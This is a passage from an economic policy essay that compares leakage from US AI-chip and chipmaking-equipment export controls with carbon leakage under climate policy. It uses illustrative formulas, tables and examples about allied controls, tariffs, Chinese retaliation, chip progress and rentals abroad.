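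Matching allied controls can close the gap that designing out opens. A Japanese toolmaker that has removed every American part still needs a Japanese licence if Tokyo adopts the same control. Suppose American firms supply 40% of the machines of some type that China buys, Japanese firms 30%, Dutch firms 20% and Chinese firms 10%. With a supply elasticity of 2 for the unrestricted sellers and a demand elasticity of 1, the earlier formula gives these leakage rates:

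| Countries with the control | Share of unrestricted suppliers | Leakage rate |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 60% | 55% |
| United States and Japan | 30% | 38% |
| United States, Japan and the Netherlands | 10% | 17% |

The formula is accurate only for small cuts in supply, but it shows why the last ally to join can matter as much as the first. In this example, each ally reduces leakage by 17 to 21 percentage points, although the Netherlands supplies fewer machines than Japan.

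Allied countries' controls match only if they cover the same goods and begin at about the same time. Chinese chipmakers stockpiled before the Japanese and Dutch controls of 2023 took effect, and both countries left some older machines unrestricted. Allied governments could prevent stockpiling by coordinating in private and enforcing the controls immediately, but they would still have to agree on which machines to restrict.

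Persuading allies to match an export control is harder than persuading a government to tax carbon in response to CBAM. A government that taxes carbon collects revenue that would otherwise go to the EU, but an ally that matches an export control collects no revenue and its firms lose sales. Staying out also becomes more profitable as more allies join, because the remaining sellers face fewer competitors.

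The United States can encourage allies to adopt similar export controls by exempting those that do from the Foreign Direct Product Rule. In December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands from a new version of the rule covering chipmaking equipment, so their firms could deal with their own governments instead of seeking American licences. The exemption appeals least to countries whose firms use little American technology, because the rule has little reach over those firms anyway.

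The effect of allied controls also depends on which products they cover. In the illustrative calculation for 2026, China's replacement supply consisted of smuggled chips, rented chips and Chinese production. Third countries made no legal sales of AI chips to China, so more allied controls on finished AI chips would have changed little. Controls on chipmaking machines and memory could have done more, because Chinese factories still need both from abroad.

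That calculation gave a leakage rate of 33%, assuming the controls caused half the growth in Chinese output. Tighter allied controls that reduced Chinese output by 250,000 H100-equivalents would lower the rate to 26%. Ending the extra rented capacity instead would lower it to 24%. Both figures depend on the original calculation's rough assumptions, but they suggest that closing the rental gap could reduce leakage about as much as substantially tightening equipment controls.

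### Taxing products that contain Chinese chips

A tariff on goods containing Chinese chips would look most like CBAM, especially its extension to downstream products. The United States would charge importers of cars, routers or washing machines for the Chinese chips inside them. Chinese chipmakers would sell less and have less money for new factories. This could slow the growth of China's domestic supply, since companies such as SMIC make both ordinary and advanced chips.

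But the tariff would miss most of the leakage that concerns Washington. Chinese AI chips go mainly into data centres in China, and their output is software and services, such as AI models, that can reach American users without passing through customs. Lower export earnings would affect the supply of AI chips only indirectly, and perhaps very little while Chinese chipmakers have more orders than they can fill.

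The tariff would also face CBAM's problems with data and shuffling. Customs officers would have to know who made each chip in a product, and a washing machine may contain dozens from several suppliers. Suppose a factory makes 10 million routers a year, half with Chinese chips and half with Taiwanese ones, and sells 3 million to the United States. After a tariff, it can fill its American orders with the Taiwanese-chip routers and sell the rest elsewhere. The United States would then collect no tariff on them, and Chinese chipmakers would sell as many chips as before.

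For many products, the charge would also be too small to influence buyers. A 50% tariff on $4 worth of chips adds $2, or 1%, to the cost of a $200 router. Under the EU's 5% criterion, the router would not be worth covering. A tariff on the router's full value would have more effect, but it would mostly tax parts other than chips.

### Paying American firms for lost sales

Governments could also compensate companies that lose Chinese customers, much as they give free carbon permits to industries at risk of leakage. Permits tied to output help a steelmaker keep orders that a foreign mill would otherwise fill. But a subsidy can't bring back a chip company's Chinese orders, and it doesn't change China's demand for replacements.

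Support could still reduce leakage over a longer period. If it pays for research that keeps American machines ahead, foreign companies will find it harder to replace them, and the Foreign Direct Product Rule will keep more of its reach. For this purpose, the money should go to the technologies that foreign suppliers find hardest to replace, which may not belong to the companies with the largest losses in China.

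Governments may also pay firms that need no help, as happened when free carbon permits produced windfall profits. During a shortage, a subsidy based on lost sales to China would pay Nvidia for chips it could sell to other buyers. A narrower scheme might cover only stock that a new control makes hard to sell, such as Nvidia's H20s in 2025.

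## Where the analogy fails: strategic goods and an opponent who responds

A carbon border charge affects firms that want to sell more and pay less. Chip controls also have to contend with the Chinese government, which has goals that prices don't reflect, such as independence from American suppliers. The importance of a chip also depends on who uses it, when and for what, whereas every tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage.

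It also depends on the aim of the controls. American officials have pursued at least three aims: keeping computing power from China's military, keeping Chinese AI developers behind American ones, and keeping other countries dependent on American technology. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November 2026 rule, it promised both to promote "the global adoption of American technology" and to stop uses that threaten national security. These aims can conflict, because selling chips to China makes Chinese buyers more dependent on American technology but also strengthens Chinese AI developers. The think tank CNAS (2025) also warns of the controls being used as leverage in trade talks, and urges Washington to say which controls are not negotiable.

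### Who uses the chip

The harm from a chip depends on how it is used, whereas carbon dioxide warms the planet equally whether it comes from a hospital or a tank factory. A chip that helps to design missiles can do far more harm than an identical one that recommends videos. Christoph acknowledges this limit to the analogy ("Compute is not harm") but still proposes carbon-style permits for AI training.

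Alekseev and Lin (2025), in *Trade Policy in the Shadow of Conflict*, express the difference as a formula. They study dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, and derive the best export tax for a country that cares about its own consumption and about its military strength relative to a rival's. In a simple version with two countries, leaving out the rival's tariffs and the ordinary gains from market power, the formula is:

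(τ − 1) ÷ τ = (w × m − d) ÷ σ

Here τ is the price with the tax divided by the price without it. The share of each dollar of exports that ends up with the rival's military, including inside other products, is m, and the share that returns home inside imports is d. The weight w measures how much the exporter cares about the military contest relative to domestic consumption, and σ is the absolute value of the rival's demand elasticity.

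In Alekseev and Lin's example for American chips, 20 cents in each dollar goes to the Chinese military and 10 cents comes back to the United States in electronics. If w is 1 and σ, which measures how easily China can replace American chips, is 2, the best tax is about 5%. If military tension raises w to 5, the best tax rises to 82%. If China can also replace American chips easily, so that σ is 10, the best tax falls to 10%. When the government can choose only between a ban and free trade, a ban can be the better policy if the best tax is high.

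The US government has come close to imposing such a tax. According to AsiaOne, the H200 arrangement imposed a 25% tariff on eligible chips that pass through the United States on their way to China. With the same values of 20 and 10 cents and a σ of 2, the formula gives 25% if w is 2.5.

A carbon tax has no counterpart to m, because every tonne emitted does harm. But both taxes charge for a harm that buyers and sellers ignore. An analyst could therefore weight each replacement chip by the harm its user might do, as studies of oil supply weight each barrel by its emissions.

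The target's government can decide who gets the replacements. Suppose a control denies China 100 units of computing capacity, 20 of them for the military, and China obtains 30 replacement units. The overall leakage rate is 30%. But if Beijing serves the military first, the military recovers all 20 of its units, so leakage is 100% when measured against the aim of weakening the military. Civilian users recover only 10 of their 80 units.

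Alekseev and Lin find a similar effect in a simulated contest between the United States and China. The best American export taxes, which apply to all goods and not only chips, improve the American military position relative to China's by 1.7% if the Chinese military's share of household budgets is fixed. If the Chinese government can change how much it taxes households for defence, the gain shrinks to 0.3%.

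Armies can often use civilian chips instead of military ones, and chips are easy to stockpile. Access to advanced AI chips may therefore limit innovation without limiting weapons production. A missile needs a few chips, often old ones, while a large AI model needs many thousands of new ones. A 30% leakage rate could leave missile production unaffected and still hold back AI training.

### When Beijing refuses the chips

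In most models of carbon leakage, people outside the regulated area simply respond to prices. The governments in Michael Hoel's model act more deliberately, but only to save money. China's government may accept a loss to escape dependence on American suppliers.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) explains why it can be rational for a government to accept a loss. In the model, a dominant country threatens to withdraw an important input unless others meet its demands. A target gives in only if doing so would hurt it less than losing the input, so the dominant country's power depends on how much worse off the target would be without the input. A government that expects such pressure can reduce this power in advance by subsidising a domestic alternative and restricting use of the foreign product.

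Power grows steeply as a supplier approaches full control of the market. Clayton and colleagues stress how much more power a country has with 95% of an input than with 85%. In a simple version of the demand model they use, cutting off a supplier that receives a share s of a buyer's spending multiplies the cost of the input by:

(1 − s)^(−1 ÷ (σ − 1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution between suppliers. If σ is 3, the cost doubles when s is 75%, rises 2.6-fold when it is 85%, and rises 4.5-fold when it is 95%. Because a small fall in s from a high level reduces the cost so much, Huawei can weaken American leverage without matching Nvidia. Clayton and colleagues apply their theory mainly to financial services, but it suits chips too, because a chip's software improves as more people use the chip.

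Beijing's treatment of the H200 fits this theory. Washington approved sales to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to AsiaOne. In July 2026, *China Weighs Reversing Its Own NVIDIA Ban* (Zafar, 2026) reported that Beijing might let in 200,000 H200s, less than half the number Chinese firms had requested. In August, Beijing was granting import licences case by case. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that companies had to keep most of the chips Washington allowed them to buy, thought to be up to 100,000 per company, outside the mainland. Most of those chips had to stay in Hong Kong, which could not supply enough power to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. By November, several large internet companies had obtained only about 10,000 each.

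Chinese companies wanted Nvidia's chips, but their government held the companies back. A company that buys from Nvidia gets a better chip, but it also leaves Huawei with one fewer customer and makes China slightly more vulnerable. Beijing has reason to consider those harms, while the company has little reason to do so.

The Chinese government can also retaliate. According to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026), China introduced export controls on some rare earths in April 2025 and greatly expanded them in October. Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) reports that the October rules also covered goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as the Foreign Direct Product Rule covers foreign chips made with American technology. China suspended the October rules for a year after a summit between Presidents Trump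 and Xi, then extended the suspension in November 2026 to 10 January 2027. It still requires licences for seven elements, including two critical for the strongest magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles.

China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, which puts it on the steep part of the power curve. In Alekseev and Lin's simulation, when each country acts alone, restricting exports gives China a military advantage of 2.1% and the United States one of 1.7%. If its allies join in, the United States' policy has three times the effect of China's. Shipping goods through other countries cuts these effects by more than half.

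Retaliation supplies no chips, so it isn't leakage, but it can do enough harm that a government drops a control, even one with a leakage rate of zero. Trump announced after a meeting with Xi that he would allow H200 sales to China. China's rare earth controls may have been only one reason, because Nvidia's chief executive had also lobbied for months.

Countries outside a climate policy don't always respond passively to prices either. Oil exporters with market power adjust their output, and the BRICS countries have attacked the EU's border charge. The supply formula can also allow for a determined government, since subsidies for domestic chips make Chinese supply more responsive to a shortage. But the control itself may change that government's policy. An elasticity estimated before 2022 could describe how Chinese chipmakers responded to prices and still be of little use for predicting what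 they would do once Beijing decided to replace Nvidia.

In the basic model of Clayton and colleagues, fear of coercion leads every other country to stop using the dominant country's services, which leaves all of them worse off. The dominant country can keep more customers and more power by committing to limits on its coercion. For chips, this suggests that narrow, predictable controls would give China less reason to build replacements than broad threats that change with each round of trade talks.

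### How much delay is worth

The warming that carbon dioxide causes depends mainly on the total amount ever emitted, so a tonne that leaks in five years' time will do almost as much damage as one that leaks today. Timing matters more for a chip control that aims at a technological lead, because much better chips will be available by the time a replacement arrives five years late.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measures the progress of these chips from the mid-2000s to 2025. Their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, which AI developers use heavily, doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chip is about 11 times as fast as the best chip five years earlier.

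Suppose a control denies China 100 units of computing a year for ten years. China replaces none of them in the first five years and 80 units a year in the next five. Over the decade, it replaces 400 of the 1,000 units, a leakage rate of 40%. If each year's computing is worth 30% less than the previous year's, because early capacity matters more in a race, the weighted leakage rate is only 12%.

The 30% discount rate is an assumption, and it suits only the aim of keeping a lead. If Washington wants China to depend on American chips in 2040, discounting the later years would hide a failure to achieve that. The first years of a control may also achieve less than later ones because of stockpiles. In Alekseev and Lin's simulation, trade policy has twice the effect once stockpiles run out.

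Delay has some value in climate policy too, because later emissions give engineers more time to make clean technology cheap. This is why economists worry about the green paradox. But climate damage does not depend on one country's lead over another. A country can also lengthen its lead by advancing faster, as well as by slowing its rival. Alekseev and Lin find that supporting domestic industry does five times as much for military advantage as trade policy, because most defence production is domestic.

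Washington can also shorten its own lead. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the recent change in US rules reduces the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips from 23.6-fold to 3.54-fold. If performance doubles every 1.43 years, those gaps correspond to about 6.5 and 2.6 years of progress. The comparison is between single chips and does not account for how many China may buy, but it shows that a licensing decision can matter as much as years of leakage.

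### Chips are harder to add up than tonnes

Every tonne of carbon dioxide counts the same as any other, but chips differ in arithmetic speed, memory and software, which improve at different rates. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory size and bandwidth on Nvidia's chips doubled about every 3.3 to 3.4 years, less than half as often as 16-bit arithmetic speed.

The same replacement can give very different leakage rates depending on whether we measure arithmetic speed or memory bandwidth. Suppose a control denies China 100,000 of the newest chips and China obtains 300,000 chips that are five years behind. At the average rates of progress, each older chip has about one eleventh of the arithmetic speed of a new one and a little over a third of the memory bandwidth. The 300,000 chips replace 27% of the missing arithmetic but about 107% of the missing bandwidth. Leakage would look modest to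 a company that needs fast arithmetic to train a large model, and complete to one whose work mostly involves moving data.

Climate scientists face a milder version of this problem when they add methane emissions to carbon dioxide emissions. They convert the methane into "CO2-equivalents", and the result depends on the period they choose. A tonne of methane counts as roughly 30 tonnes of carbon dioxide over a century but about 80 over twenty years. Economists still use the combined figures, so a common unit for chips needn't be perfect to be useful. Calculating separate leakage rates for training models and running them would help.

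Chips may also be more interchangeable than their specifications suggest. In the 1990s, the United States restricted exports of computers and processors above a speed threshold. According to CEPA, buyers got around the threshold by combining slower chips, and rapid progress kept making it obsolete. But combined chips need fast connections and software that can divide the work, and developers have had trouble with Huawei's software. A common unit based on hardware would not account for differences in software.

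### When an expensive replacement is a partial success

A country that denies chips to a rival wants to raise the rival's costs, whereas a country with a carbon price has no wish to make steel more expensive for foreigners. The carbon policy leaks if it causes foreign emissions to rise. If China replaces every missing chip but pays three times as much, the export control's leakage rate is 100%, yet the control has cost China money it could have spent on something else.

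At the prices Epoch AI gives, a $20,000 Huawei chip does about as much low-precision arithmetic as $5,900 worth of Nvidia hardware. The Chinese buyer therefore pays about $14,100 more than it would for equivalent Nvidia hardware. China as a whole loses less than that, because part of the price is Huawei's profit. If that profit were $8,000, to take an illustrative figure, China would lose $6,100. The other $8,000 would stay in China with Huawei, which could spend it on developing a better chip.

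Higher prices for imported machines are a clearer loss for China, since the money leaves the country. If Chinese buyers paid more for the same machines in the rush of 2023, part of the surge in Dutch and Japanese sales was a cost the controls imposed on China rather than leakage.

Analysts disagree about how much controls achieve by raising an opponent's costs. James Lewis of CEPA accepts that controls can make an opponent's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but argues that the effect is too small to give the United States an advantage or to make up for the harm to American industry. He acknowledges a few successes, such as controls on designs for military jet engine parts, where the know-how was as important as the product. He relies on past cases he selected, which don't establish how large the effect is for AI chips, where the performance gap is unusually wide.

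Climate policy can also raise foreign costs on purpose, as a border carbon charge does. But the higher cost is only a means of cutting emissions, and a mill that pays the charge and emits as much as before has not helped the climate. With chip controls, raising China's costs is itself a goal, so analysts should report the leakage rate alongside the extra cost to China of each replaced unit.

### What remains when the policy ends

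If a government repeals a carbon price, some of the lost production may return, because the extra cost is gone and foreign customers who switched suppliers can switch back. But China's chip industry would remain if Washington lifted its controls, because the factories would already exist and the engineers would have the experience.

The contrast is weaker for investment. Suppose steel costs the same to make in two countries, and moving a mill in either direction costs the equivalent of €10 per tonne of steel. A carbon cost of €15 per tonne drives the mill abroad. If the government then repeals the carbon price, moving back would cost the owner another €10 per tonne and gain nothing, so the mill stays abroad. Carbon leakage through lost sales may be reversible while leakage through new plants is not.

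Chip leakage is not always permanent either. The United States restricted encryption exports until 1999, and CEPA reports that American software companies were losing ground to foreign ones but overtook them once the restrictions ended. American satellite companies, by contrast, lost much of their market. CNAS's *For Effective Controls, Build Coalitions* (2020) reports that their share of the commercial satellite market fell from 73% in 1995 to 25% in 2005, under tighter controls than other countries had. Meanwhile, the EU had subsidised its own makers of satellite parts. Customers can change software fairly cheaply, whereas new suppliers of satellite parts have factories and government support.

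The H200 provides a partial test of whether leakage in AI chips reverses when controls are relaxed, since the best American chips remained under control. Washington relaxed its policy on the H200 in January 2026, and Chinese companies asked for far more chips than Beijing would let in. Much of the leakage might have reversed on commercial grounds alone, but the Chinese government prevented it. This suggests that Beijing's fears now contribute as much to the lasting effect of the controls as Huawei's ability to make chips.

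Chinese chip factories that outlast an export control weaken any later American threat to cut off supplies. They do not further undermine the aim of denying China chips, because once Washington lifts the control, China can buy American chips whether or not it makes its own. A leakage rate leaves out the weakened threat because it divides by the supply denied, which falls to zero when the control ends.

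### Climate policy as industrial rivalry

Governments want to make the steel, cars and batteries of a low-carbon economy as well as cut emissions, which makes these contrasts less sharp. In 2021 the United States and the EU began negotiating a steel agreement that would have favoured low-carbon producers and restricted imports from countries with excess capacity, such as China. They missed their 2023 deadline. In 2024 the United States imposed a 100% tariff on Chinese electric cars, and the EU added its own duties to offset Chinese subsidies.

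The governments in these disputes behave much as they do over chips. They subsidise domestic producers, fear dependence on one foreign supplier and threaten to retaliate. The dispute over rare earths affects both fields, because wind turbines and electric cars need the same magnets as missiles. So a model of carbon leakage in which foreign governments never react is out of date for climate policy too.

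A Chinese solar panel reduces emissions as much as an American one, so a climate policy can succeed even if a foreign rival wins the market. Chip policy, however, is often meant to prevent the rival's success. Climate policy resembles it most closely when it aims to protect an industry, but the carbon leakage rate reflects only the effect on emissions, not the loss of industry.

### Four transactions under three aims

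The table applies the definition of chip leakage, and then the three aims, to four transactions.

| Transaction | Is it chip leakage? | Denying China's military | Keeping Chinese AI behind | Keeping buyers dependent on US technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia sells China a licensed H200 | No | A setback if the military gets access | A setback | A success |
| A Chinese firm rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia | Yes, if it rents because it cannot import them | Probably a small setback | A setback | Mostly a success |
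| A Japanese toolmaker sells China an extra machine | Only if it replaces a denied American one | Depends on what the machine makes | A setback after some years, if it makes advanced chips | A setback, though China still depends on an ally |
| Huawei sells a chip in a third country | No | No direct effect | A small gain now, a possible setback later | A setback |

A licensed H200 is not leakage, since Washington allowed the sale, but it still gives a Chinese developer more computing power. Whether it helps the Chinese military depends on how well the exporter and the buyer keep to the licence conditions. The sale may also take an order from Huawei, though Huawei already has more orders than it can fill and would probably sell its own chip to another customer. Selling the H200 best serves the third aim, taking business from Huawei, which is also why Beijing has been reluctant to let the chip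 into the country.

Renting chips in Malaysia gives a Chinese developer nearly the same computing power as owning them. ABC News cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI computing by the end of 2027. But a military would probably hesitate to put secret work on machines that a foreign company runs.

Rented capacity can disappear quickly, unlike a new factory. After the November 2026 rule, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that everyone in China would have less access to advanced computing and that his company's next AI models would probably take longer to train. Morrison Foerster explains that the rule also covers data centres that take on Chinese customers after receiving the chips. Rentals below the rule's threshold remain legal, but they are still leakage if the control caused them.

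The Japanese toolmaker's sale is the hardest to classify, since nobody can observe whether China would have bought the machine anyway. The effect of the sale lasts as long as the machine runs. A machine that helps make advanced processors could add thousands of them a year once the factory has installed it and learned to use it, while one that makes ordinary chips for cars does little for Chinese AI. The sale also shifts China's dependence from the United States to Japan, which is a loss for American companies, but Japan can still restrict later machines, spare parts and repairs.

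Sales in third countries count differently in the two kinds of leakage. If a carbon price leads a foreign steel mill to win an order in a third country, the mill's extra emissions are carbon leakage. When Huawei sells a chip to a data centre in, say, Brazil, China gains no replacement supply, and as long as Chinese buyers are waiting more than a year for chips, they have one fewer. The sale is leakage only if the export control caused it and the data centre rents the chip to Chinese users who could not import American ones. But any such sale earns Huawei money for its next design and gives foreign programmers a reason to learn its software. Under the third aim, it could do more damage than a sale in China, where Beijing is already steering customers away from Nvidia.
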